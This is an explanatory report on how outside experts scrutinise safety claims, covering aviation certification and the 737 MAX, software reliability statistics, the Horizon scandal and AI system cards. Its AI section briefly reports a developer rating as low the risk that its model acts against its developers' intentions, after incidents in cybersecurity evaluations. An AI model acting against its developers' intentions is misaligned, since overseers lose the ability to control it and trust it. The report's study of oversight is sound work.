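# How informal expert communities test companies' safety claims

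## Corporate safety claims and the outsiders who check them

A company makes a safety claim when it tells the public or a regulator that its product is acceptably safe, or that a given risk is low. An aircraft manufacturer does this when it applies for a certificate, a carmaker when it advertises a low crash rate, and an AI developer when it describes a newly released model's risk of catastrophe as very low. The company supports its claim with safety documentation, such as written analysis, test results or statistics. Regulators and auditors check some of this material, and so do people nobody appointed, including safety engineers on mailing lists, pilots on web forums, specialist bloggers, and researchers who read a new AI model's test report on the day it comes out. What these outsiders can find depends a good deal on the form of the documentation and on who has already examined it.

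### The documents and their usual checkers

Aviation has the most formal system. A system safety assessment is the manufacturer's analysis of how a system can fail, how badly and how often. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes an accepted way of doing one in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The manufacturer identifies each "failure condition" and gives it a severity class. A minor condition might slightly raise the crew's workload. A major one significantly cuts safety margins, and a hazardous one can overload the pilots so much that they can't be relied on to do their tasks. A catastrophic condition kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The more severe the class, the rarer the condition must be. Catastrophic conditions must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of all aircraft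 of that type. When engineers put a number on this, they divide the predicted number of occurrences over the life of the fleet by the hours the fleet will fly. In addition, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

If an engineer puts a failure in the "major" severity class because they assume pilots will react in time, the single-failure rule no longer applies and a less thorough analysis is enough. A wrong assumption about pilots can therefore lead to a reassuring result even when the arithmetic is correct.

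The regulator is supposed to catch such errors, but company employees do part of its work. US law lets the FAA delegate certification tasks to qualified staff at the manufacturer, who act for the government but are paid by the company. The FAA delegates because it has limited staff, the manufacturer's engineers know the product best, and aviation authorities around the world do the same, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk designs and keep the novel and critical ones. But in an internal Boeing survey of November 2016, 39 percent of these delegated employees reported "undue pressure", and the committee found several cases in which they had not passed safety information to the FAA because no rule required them to.

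An international panel of regulators had reached much the same view a year before the committee's report, which a reader might suspect of some partisanship because Democratic staff wrote it. According to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both 737 MAX crashes, to assess Boeing's certification work on it properly. But the panel also wrote, in a passage quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*, that with adequate FAA oversight, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety".

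There had been a lapse before the 737 MAX. In 2013 regulators grounded another Boeing aircraft, the 787, after its lithium batteries caught fire twice. According to the House Committee, US accident investigators concluded that Boeing's assessment had left out the most severe effects of a battery fire and that the FAA's reviewers had missed this. Outsiders had little chance of noticing it either, because manufacturers treat these assessments as confidential.

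A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence requires safety cases for its equipment, and its guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". The project team has to show that the system meets its safety requirements, that these were the right requirements, and that the people in key roles were competent to fill them. Work on the case starts when the system is still a concept and continues while it is in service, with shorter reports summarising the case at each stage.

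This format is the most useful one for critics because it sets out each step from evidence to conclusion, so a reader can point to the step that fails. But few critics get to read a document written this way. The ministry's guidance provides for independent review "where necessary", and it opens unclassified safety documents to other government departments, regulators and "authorised public representatives", which doesn't include engineers who are merely curious.

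Anyone can read the crash statistics a carmaker publishes, and nobody has to approve them before publication. The carmaker divides miles driven by crashes and compares the result with a figure for ordinary drivers. The arithmetic is simple, but the company has to judge which collisions count, what kind of road the miles come from and which drivers make a fair comparison. It also keeps the underlying records, so outsiders can choose a different comparison group but can seldom recalculate the company's own figure.

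### From model cards to system cards

AI developers put most of their evidence into a system card (some call it a model card), a report they publish with a model on its test results, risks and safeguards. The format began as a record of one to two pages, which *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that developers attach to each trained model. It would cover the model's intended uses, the uses it was not fit for, the data behind the tests, and results broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type. Mitchell and her colleagues were worried about bias. Researchers had found that commercial face-recognition systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, but only after the systems were in use. The proposal already accepted that companies might disclose less than universities, and it did not require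 developers to reveal proprietary training methods.

*System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) traces how system cards developed. In 2022 Meta published a "system card" for the ranking of the Instagram feed, reasoning that a product contains many models and that a card for only one of them misses most of what matters. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 then added safety testing of a general-purpose model, in which more than fifty outside experts tried to make it misbehave. By June 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, ran to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Even the reviewer, who reads these cards regularly, chose to gloss over whatever had changed little since the previous ones. A later review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 The System Card*, treats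 a card of more than 200 pages as normal.

A modern card relies on the company's safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. To apply the policy, the company runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for novel ones, but conceded that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It rated the risk that the model might act against its developers' intentions as "very low". By September, in the card for the successor models, Anthropic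 had raised that rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Part of its reasoning is in a separate risk report, which the company published with redactions.

Developers mostly check their own cards. The companies began publishing them voluntarily and, as Samadi observes, still control what they contain. Some outside evaluators take part, and the nonprofit METR and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model in the June card before its release. But a reader often cannot tell how much freedom such evaluators had. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by third parties, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 on the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 on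 how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

### Who counts as an outsider

An informal expert community consists of people with relevant expertise who examine a product or document without a contract with its maker or a legal duty to do so. Regulators have such a duty, and can also demand papers that the public never sees. Paid auditors and AI evaluators such as METR work under contract, and usually see more than the public but on terms agreed with the developer. Trade unions are a less obvious case. A pilots' union has expertise and no contract with the manufacturer, but it owes a duty to its members and has a recognised role in formal discussions. Whistleblowers differ from outside experts because their evidence comes from inside the company.

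Many of the experts in these informal communities are academics or work for research institutes, and some have done paid work for the industry at other times. Real cases also involve both insiders and outsiders. When the House Committee argued that the FAA's procedure for approving modified aircraft was inadequate, it relied on a letter from a serving Boeing engineer and an article by a law professor in Memphis. Nobody could say afterwards how much weight each had carried.

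### What they can do without inside access

The easiest method is to read the document and check whether its conclusion follows from its evidence. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, did this for three AI model reports from spring 2025, using a checklist for chemical and biological tests. Seven items on the list appeared in none of the reports. No company fully described its elicitation, the effort made in a test to bring out a model's best performance, and none specified what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues compared the same results with published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the comparison is inexact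 because the humans had taken a harder version of one test. None of this required access to the models. Simula, a Norwegian research centre, used the same method in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, comparing the card with earlier ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google without testing the models. The method is limited because a badly supported claim may still be true.

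Testing the product gets round that limit. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave it a score of 59 percent on a virology test, the same as the older o1, so there appeared to have been no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one right answer from a list. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every right answer, and o3 scored 44 percent against 35 for o1. Reed and colleagues, who describe the case, suggest that scores on the easier version may have hit a ceiling. They also note that SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI's use of the easier version was hardly concealment.

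Outsiders can often test an AI company's safety claims for the price of a subscription. This kind of testing is much harder in aviation, where a critic can't buy an airliner and disable a sensor to see what happens. But outsiders can test only the AI models that are on sale, and Anthropic limited Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners.

Comparing a company's conduct with its published promises is the check that takes the least technical skill. If a company has promised to publish a safety report with each major model, a reader only needs to know the release date and look for the report on the company's website. Outsiders have caught several AI developers breaking promises this way. Such findings are hard to dispute but narrow, since a late report does not mean the model is dangerous. The method also works only on promises specific enough to check,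 so a company can avoid scrutiny by making its next promise vaguer.

### How to tell whether criticism worked

A criticism can reach several levels of effect:

1. Published: the criticism is out where other people can read it.
2. Answered: the company replies to the substance, in public or to the critic.
3. Document corrected: the company changes the text, the figures or the method behind them.
4. Product changed: the company alters, restricts or withdraws the thing itself.
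5. Rule changed: a regulator or legislature alters what all companies must do.

This order is only approximate. A company may quietly fix a product without ever responding to anyone, and a legislature may act while the company still insists that nothing was wrong.

It is often hard to establish whether outside critics caused a correction. The day after the Fable 5 card appeared, the programmer Simon Willison objected on his blog to a passage about hidden interference with certain requests. He soon added that Anthropic had reversed the policy (Willison, 2026). He credited "widespread outrage from the research community", which is probably right, but the reversal cannot be attributed to any single critic. On June 25 Anthropic also corrected a central safety claim in the card, changing its summary of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the text. The change log does not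 indicate that an outside reader prompted this correction.

Two other measures, timing and accuracy, matter as much as the level. A warning before anyone is hurt is far more useful than the same analysis afterwards, though analysis after a first accident may still help prevent a second. Critics usually make several points, and the same person can be right that a document is flawed but wrong about the harm that will follow. Much of the harm feared from AI models has not happened, so often only the criticism of the document can be judged right or wrong.

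People's memories of past cases are least reliable as a guide to how accurate outside critics are. After a crash, journalists and investigators look for someone who predicted it, and they often find one. Few people go back through the forum threads that raised alarms about aircraft that then flew safely for thirty years. The well-known cases are therefore mostly ones in which the critics were right, so they don't show how often an alarmed expert on a mailing list is wrong.

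## Mailing lists for safety engineers: RISKS and the System Safety List

Engineers have discussed computer safety on mailing lists since the 1980s. The RISKS Digest collected reports of computer failures for a very large readership. The System Safety List is a smaller forum where people who write and assess safety documentation argue with one another. Neither list can compel a company to act, so their influence depends on whether someone with authority adopts the members' arguments.

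### The RISKS Digest

RISKS came out of a dispute over missile defence within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer scientists. Some council members wanted the ACM to condemn President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", as too risky. The rest of the council disliked the idea, according to Garfinkel's profile *The Dean of Disaster* (*Wired*, December 1993). As a compromise, ACM president Adele Goldberg asked Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI International to set up a public forum on the risks of computers.

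The first issue of RISKS came out on August 1, 1985. According to RISKS Forum's *RISKS-1.46* (1986), it included a council resolution and an item on David Parnas, a software engineer who had resigned that summer from a panel advising on the missile shield's computing. Parnas argued that nobody could ever trust the software because nobody could test it under the conditions of a real attack. Four weeks after the first issue, he debated this in RISKS Forum's *RISKS-1.2* (1985) with John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, and several others.

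Neumann moderated every issue himself, choosing among readers' emailed contributions, compiling them into a digest and adding comments signed "PGN". RISKS Forum's *RISKS DIGEST 16.85* (1995) is a fairly ordinary example. One reader warned that an incomplete fix for a security hole in web-server software was circulating among websites, so many administrators probably thought they were safe when they weren't. Three readers answered a question from an earlier issue about what, other than malicious programming, could explain damaged files on an online service. They suggested more mundane causes, such as a faulty disk controller, and one objected to blaming a hacker without evidence. Another reader explained why unplugging the keyboard stopped a Sun workstation, and Neumann listed seven more who had sent similar explanations. A mistaken or alarmist post could thus attract corrections within days.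 Neumann also included an item about a police sting involving a fake prize draw, which he admitted was "not really RISKS related".

In 1993 Neumann guessed that RISKS had about 100,000 readers, but said he had no way of telling. The New York Times obituary, *Peter G. Neumann, Who Warned of Computer Security Risks, Dies at 93*, put the following at hundreds of thousands and the number of issues at 3,195. Most of what RISKS printed concerned failures that had already happened, so it is better seen as a shared record of accidents than as a source of warnings. It also gave early notice of some government plans. Garfinkel credits it with some of the first descriptions of the Clipper chip, an encryption device proposed by the US National Security Agency. But RISKS was one of many places where people argued about these issues, and it is hard to name a product or a rule that changed because of RISKS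 alone.

The last regular issue, volume 34, number 91, is dated April 12, 2026. Neumann died on May 16, according to the list's owner, or May 17, according to Spafford and Garfinkel's *In Memoriam*. On August 25 the owner told subscribers that a group of Neumann's friends and fellow researchers was "exploring possible paths forward". That notice was still the newest message on the archive page *The RISKS Forum Mailing List* in early September, so the digest had not resumed by then. It had already been slowing down, with 87 messages in the archive from 2020 and 23 from 2025.

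### The System Safety List

The other list began at the University of York, and its archive there runs from May 1995 to June 2012. That summer the university moved its email to Google. Some subscribers distrusted a commercial service, and others had employers who barred them from using it. Peter Bernard Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University in Germany who works on the causes of accidents, set up a replacement on his faculty's server. Ladkin (2012) told the new subscribers in *The Bielefeld List* that about 150 people had joined at the start, roughly a fifth of the York membership. Some members worried that he was splitting a small community, and a few suspected him of trying to take it over.

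By October Ladkin had agreed to run the list jointly with the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association of safety engineers. Ladkin (2012) reported in *The Mailing List* that the two hosts promised a service "appropriately decoupled from any special interests". He added that he considered his new role as joint maintainer separate from his role as a participant in the arguments. Unlike RISKS, the list is a running conversation with no editor assembling issues. Academics, consultants and engineers from manufacturers discuss accidents in the news (the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes produced long threads), the wording of safety standards, and how much a record of trouble-free operation proves about software. Several sit on the committees that write the standards. Ladkin has worked on German and international standards since 2010, according to the RVS Group, his former research group at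 Bielefeld. An argument that starts on the list can therefore reach a standard through a member with a formal seat, and an outsider would then have trouble tracing it back.

The archive is public in principle, and since February 2025 Ladkin has sent a roughly monthly reminder that anyone who posts accepts this. He began after a subscriber, Costa (2025), in *Mailing list*, found that the link to old messages was broken and that the working archive required a password. Costa cared because he knew of very few comparable sources on the subject. Ladkin (2025), in *Mailing list archives reminder*, wrote that the seventeen years of York messages appeared to be no longer available, and removed the link to them. Anyone who wanted to count how often the list's early warnings proved right would have to find a private copy of those messages.

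The list was still active in 2026. On June 17, a subscriber wrote to *Risks Digest* to pass on the news of Neumann's death (Kevin, 2026).

### Why testing cannot support a billion-hour claim

These engineers' strongest tool is a calculation that needs no inside information. It concerns the most demanding figure in aviation safety, less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). This is the usual numerical reading of the "extremely improbable" standard that aircraft makers have to meet.

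The figure is less strict than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, which would fly about 100 million hours over a 30-year life. A system that only just meets the requirement has roughly a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe in that time, and an airliner has many such systems. It is hard to show that any of them meets the requirement.

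Suppose a system fails at random at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is

e^(−λT).

Now suppose the engineers run it for T hours and see no failure. They would like to rule out the possibility that the true rate is as bad as some limit, λ₀. If it were, the chance of such a clean run would be e^(−λ₀T) at most. By convention they claim 95 percent confidence when that chance is no more than 5 percent:

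e^(−λ₀T) ≤ 0.05, which means T ≥ ln(20) / λ₀ ≈ 3 / λ₀.

By the "rule of three", the most anyone can claim at 95 percent confidence after T hours without a failure is that the failure rate is below 3/T per hour. The rule also applies to separate trials, such as rocket launches. 300 launches without a failure don't rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred, since a rocket with that rate would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing all 300.

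With λ₀ set at one per billion hours, T is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years of running without a failure. Even a thousand copies running day and night would need more than three centuries. For 99 percent confidence, T rises to 4.6 billion hours. An advisory annex to IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, also lists three billion hours for the standard's strictest level, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022).

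Littlewood and Strigini, who worked in London and Pisa, preferred a version that gives the probability of future failure directly. An observer who starts with no opinion about the system and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing should put the chance of its surviving another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify only an even bet that the next thousand will be the same. An observer can start with a favourable opinion, but then the conclusion depends almost entirely on that opinion. In one of their examples, someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, and is prepared to test for a thousand, must more or less believe in the million hours before the test starts.

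Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, independently reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They set a limit ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and calculated how long a tester would expect to wait for a single failure. The wait would be over 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They noted that the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten copies.

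Butler and Finelli also tried a short cut, which was to extrapolate the fall in the failure rate as programmers find and fix bugs during testing. They used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. For the first program, the failure rate would reach the required level once testers had removed 23 bugs, but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend continued.

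Extrapolation does so badly because testers find the frequent faults first. The remaining faults each appear very rarely, so removing one hardly improves overall reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

### The manufacturers' reply

Manufacturers and many certification engineers answer that they never claimed to have tested for a billion hours. They base their confidence in software on its design, review and analysis as well as on testing. Aviation practice supports them, because the 10⁻⁹ requirement, as Littlewood and Strigini describe it, excludes software faults. Engineers calculate failure rates for physical parts, but for software they follow DO-178, an industry standard that requires more checking the more dangerous a failure would be. The current edition states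 that meeting one of its levels does not give the software a failure rate.

Littlewood and Strigini summarised this position rather unkindly, writing that the industry requires a very low failure probability and, since nobody can prove it, adopts "some other, insufficient method of certification". Some readers called that a caricature. But the reply is worth checking point by point, and the same 1993 article contains most of what is needed to do so.

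First, suppose a company has used the same design process on n earlier products, and all of them were as reliable as required. If we again start with no opinion, the chance that the next product will be too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Twenty successes out of twenty is a good record, but it still leaves about a one-in-22 chance that the new product falls short, which is far too high. The calculation also favors the company, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that somebody knows the old ones reached the target.

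Backup systems are the next safeguard, but experiments have shown that separately written programs don't fail independently. Different teams tend to get the same hard cases wrong, and they inherit the same mistakes in the specification. If two programs each failed once in 10,000 hours, and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. One analysis of experimental data, which Daniels and Tudor quote, found that letting three versions vote made the result five to nine times more reliable than a single version, a useful gain but far smaller than full independence would have given.

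A sound mathematical proof can show that a program does what its specification says, but the specification must also be right, which is harder to achieve. Daniels and Tudor believe that in both 737 MAX crashes MCAS correctly implemented its requirements, which called for it to push the nose down when a sensor failed. Appicharla (2023), in *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes*, objects that this explanation leaves out the organisational decisions behind the requirements, but on either account careful coding would not have prevented the accidents.

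A manufacturer's best evidence is the record of aircraft in service. If a fleet has flown 300 million hours without a catastrophe caused by a given system, the rule of three supports a claim of at most one such catastrophe per 100 million hours. The requirement is ten times stricter, but no test programme could come close to supporting even this claim. However, the evidence is available only after the public has flown on the aircraft, and strictly it applies only to that version of the software in that kind of use.

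Daniels and Tudor, both practising engineers, criticise the statistics from the opposite side, arguing that software doesn't fail at random in the way the formulas assume. A program with a counter that overflows after 65,535 runs will work perfectly 65,535 times and then fail. One that mishandles leap years could have run from March 2016 to the end of February 2020, about 35,000 hours, without any sign of trouble. They conclude that engineers should stop quoting failure rates for software and put the effort into better requirements and formal analysis. Their examples are sound, but they make the manufacturers' numerical problem worse, because three billion hours is an underestimate if the assumption of a constant failure rate is too favourable to the software.

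Both camps agree that no feasible amount of testing can establish the figure, but they disagree about what follows. Looking back, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that people were citing their argument to defend existing practice, on the grounds that a regulator can't ask for the impossible. They answered that good practice may well reduce faults, but that after twenty years hardly anyone had collected data on how much. They also conceded that faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more hours of operation, although the result then depended on whether the simulator and the program checking its output were correct.

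Littlewood and Strigini accepted that very reliable software exists, and gave American telephone exchanges as an example. They argued that nobody can know in advance that a new system belongs in that class, which doesn't show that any particular aircraft is dangerous. A critic outside the company can check a stated failure rate by asking how many hours this version has run in the same kind of use, and how many failures anyone has recorded. If the hours are too few to support that rate, the company must be relying on something else, and the critic can ask what it is.

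A practical alternative is to design the whole installation so that its safety doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. Draft guidance for British nuclear inspectors took this approach in 1991. It allowed safety-critical software to be credited with no better than one failure in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to supply the rest of the required reliability. By 2011, however, Littlewood and Strigini were reporting that the protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement at the Sizewell B station twenty years before.

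### Horizon and the legal presumption that computers work

Some of the same people later took a related argument to the English courts. Horizon was an accounting system, supplied by Fujitsu, that the state-owned Post Office installed in its branches from 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. It told courts, Parliament and the press that the system was "robust". This claim was about reliability rather than physical safety, but people went to prison because of it. Between 1999 and 2015 British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office brought most of those prosecutions itself.

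A rule of evidence helped it. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a prosecutor who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, the official body that proposes legal reforms, recommended repeal in 1997 because it considered the requirement burdensome and thought that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by data-entry mistakes. Parliament repealed the section, and the courts returned to the common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. A defendant can rebut the presumption, but in a case like Horizon the evidence needed is in the supplier's error logs.

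The sub-postmasters discovered the problem long before any academic wrote about the system. Alan Bates, who lost his branch in Wales in 2003, spent years contacting others in the same position. In May 2009 the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published Rebecca Thomson's investigation into seven of their cases, and Bates and others formed a campaign group later that year. In their lawsuit against the Post Office, the 555 claimants obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over, and their expert witness, Jason Coyne, worked through it. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust. He found that bugs could cause shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu staff could alter those accounts remotely.

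The safety engineers' best-known papers came after that judgment. In 2020 Ladkin, Littlewood, the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby and the software engineer Martyn Thomas published an article on the Law Commission's presumption in *Digital Evidence and Electronic Signature Law Review*, a specialist law journal whose editor, the barrister Stephen Mason, had been criticising the presumption for years. The four argued that the Law Commission had misunderstood how software fails. Large programs always contain faults, and many appear only in rare combinations of events. A system can therefore work well in thousands of branches and still produce a false figure in one, and the person looking at the screen may have no way of noticing.

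The data on rare faults that Littlewood cited in 1993 show how this can happen. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years of running would appear about twice a year in a network of 10,000 machines that are always on. Nearly every branch would honestly report that the system worked, and people at the one or two affected branches would appear to have stolen money.

Paul Marshall, a barrister who represented three of the convicted sub-postmasters in their appeals, brought the engineers' case to the government. Alex Chalk, a justice minister, had invited him to suggest improvements, and Marshall replied with a paper he wrote with Ladkin, Littlewood, Mason, Thimbleby, Thomas and others. They proposed that a party relying on computer evidence should first disclose routine records, such as its lists of known errors and software changes. If these gave reason for doubt, that party would have to prove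 that the system was reliable enough for the purpose. An overlapping group published a shorter briefing on the subject in 2022.

For several years the government left the rule alone. There is a respectable case for caution, because criminal courts handle computer records every day, from breath tests to phone logs, and requiring proof in each case would give defendants many ways to cause delay on technical grounds. That was part of the reason for scrapping section 69. The two-stage proposal is meant to address this objection by starting with documents that a competently run system should already have.

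Meanwhile the sub-postmasters were winning in other ways. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew, and quashed 39 convictions. In January 2024 a television drama about Bates made the scandal a national issue, and within five months Parliament had passed an act quashing most of the remaining convictions. The engineers can't claim much credit for either result. A commercial funder had paid for the claimants' litigation, Fujitsu's own records had supplied the proof, and the drama had created the political pressure. The engineers explained why the rule itself was wrong and worked out a replacement for it.

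In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. The ministry cited Horizon as the reason and suggested treating specialised systems like Horizon differently from everyday material such as text messages and emails. The call closed on April 15, 2025, but criminal courts must keep applying the presumption until Parliament or a higher court removes it.

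## Boeing 737 MAX: what outsiders worked out between the two crashes

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 dived into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing another 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, a type that entered service only in 2017. On both flights, the MCAS software repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave false readings.

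The crashes were nineteen weeks apart. Within five or six weeks of the first, pilots on a web forum, a former Boeing engineer and an aviation journalist had worked out much of what went wrong on the Lion Air flight, using material anyone could read. Boeing claimed that crews already had a procedure for this failure. When Indonesian investigators published their preliminary report in late November, the company called the 737 MAX "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies".

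### How MCAS worked

This account comes mainly from KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport accident investigators. The MAX had larger engines than the previous generation of 737, in redesigned housings. Boeing's early tests showed that these would probably worsen the handling at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls if that angle gets too large, and US rules say the controls must not become lighter as the aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which trims the nose down when the angle of attack is high. Boeing also had a commercial reason for adding MCAS, since it wanted the MAX to handle so much like the older 737 that pilots could switch without simulator training.

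MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. On an airliner the whole stabiliser pivots, and pilots adjust it ("trim" the aircraft) so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. The column moves only the elevators, smaller surfaces hinged to the stabiliser's rear edge, so a badly trimmed stabiliser can overpower a pilot who is pulling as hard as possible.

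The 737 MAX has two vanes that measure angle of attack, one on each side of the nose, and two flight control computers. Only one computer runs MCAS on any given flight, and it reads only the vane on its own side. A single faulty vane could therefore set off this sequence:

1. The crew, flying by hand, retract the flaps after takeoff. The computer receives a false high angle of attack and moves the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees.
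2. The nose drops and the pilot pulls back on the column. On earlier 737s this cuts off any nose-down trim, but Boeing disabled the cutoff while MCAS is active, because the system has to work against a pilot who is pulling the nose up.
3. The pilot presses the trim switch on the control wheel, which stops MCAS and brings the nose back up.
4. Five seconds after the pilot releases the switch, MCAS starts again if the reading is still high.
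5. If the pilot has not reversed all of the previous movement, the next one adds to what is left. The stabiliser can go only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two full cycles without correction are enough to reach the limit.

Pilots could keep control by holding the trim switch each time until the force on the column was gone. They could also disconnect the trim motor with two cutout switches between the seats, then trim with a hand wheel. Boeing's checklist for the second method was called "Runaway Stabilizer".

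The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left vane, and the new one read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS activated 12 times in the 3 minutes and 40 seconds before the crew found the cutout switches. They flew on to Jakarta, but the captain's report didn't mention the switches or the stick shaker, a stall warning that had been vibrating the control column since takeoff. The next morning, another captain countered MCAS repeatedly and then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed too briefly each time. The force on the column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75, and the aircraft kept descending.

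None of these pilots had read about MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. The company proposed this to the FAA in March 2016, arguing that the system worked in the background, that crews would not encounter it in normal operation, and that existing procedures covered any failure. The FAA agreed, but nobody recorded the reasoning in minutes. The crews also lacked a warning that the two vanes disagreed. Boeing had meant this alert to be standard, but the delivered software displayed it only for the roughly 20 percent of airlines that had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it didn't affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020.

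### What readers made of the first documents

On November 6, 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings, and the next day the FAA issued an emergency directive based on it. Neither document named MCAS. Boeing wrote that the "pitch trim system" could push the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time and start again five seconds after the pilot stopped it. The remedy was the existing runaway stabilizer checklist. The FAA added that a single false reading could lead to large losses of altitude and "possible impact with terrain".

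Pilots and engineers soon examined both texts in *Indonesian aircraft missing off Jakarta* (2018), a thread on the Professional Pilots Rumour Network (PPRuNe). Most people there use pseudonyms, and airline captains post alongside private pilots and interested passengers. Thirty-seven minutes after someone posted Boeing's bulletin, a reader asked why an aircraft with two sensors should follow one of them instead of flagging that they differed. The next day, another poster quoted the maintenance manual for the larger Boeing 777, which uses the middle of three values: the left reading, the right reading and a calculated estimate.

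Others examined the remedy. On November 7 one poster objected that trim isn't a runaway if it stops when the pilot intervenes and restarts a few seconds later, but admitted that this was perhaps "being picky". Two days later another explained that the distinction mattered because pilots usually reach for the cutout switches when they get a warning or see the trim wheel turning continuously, and the Lion Air crew had probably had neither. A third set out a likely sequence in which the crew worked through the checklist for unreliable airspeed while the stabiliser moved further down with each cycle. All this was close to what KNKT concluded a year later. But the first poster had also written that most pilots would use the switches after the second or third repetition, although one crew had needed 12 repetitions and the other never used them.

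Many posters blamed the airline. One thought neither the aircraft's design nor its certification was a cause. Another thought maintenance and training were the main contributors, reasoning that the existing procedure should have let the crew land safely. They were partly right about maintenance. KNKT found that Lion Air's crews and mechanics had repeatedly failed to report or follow up faults, and that the photographs the Denpasar engineer gave as proof of a successful sensor test showed a different aircraft.

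Until November 10, most posters in the thread also wrongly assumed that the fault lay in the Speed Trim System, an older function that makes small trim changes as speed varies. They couldn't see why it would use angle of attack. Then someone posted a memo from the safety committee of the Allied Pilots Association, the union of American Airlines' pilots. It contained Boeing's description of MCAS, including the 2.5-degree limit and the rate of 0.27 degrees per second. Dividing the limit by the rate gives about nine seconds, which fits the "up to 10 seconds" in the bulletin. One reader called it the "missing puzzle piece" and couldn't see how Boeing could keep the system in its present form.

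The union's committee was calmer. It told members that this was the first description of the system they had seen, and that the directive did not address the underlying design. But it compared the problem to an engine failure, which pilots know how to handle.

### Lemme and Fehrm read the flight data

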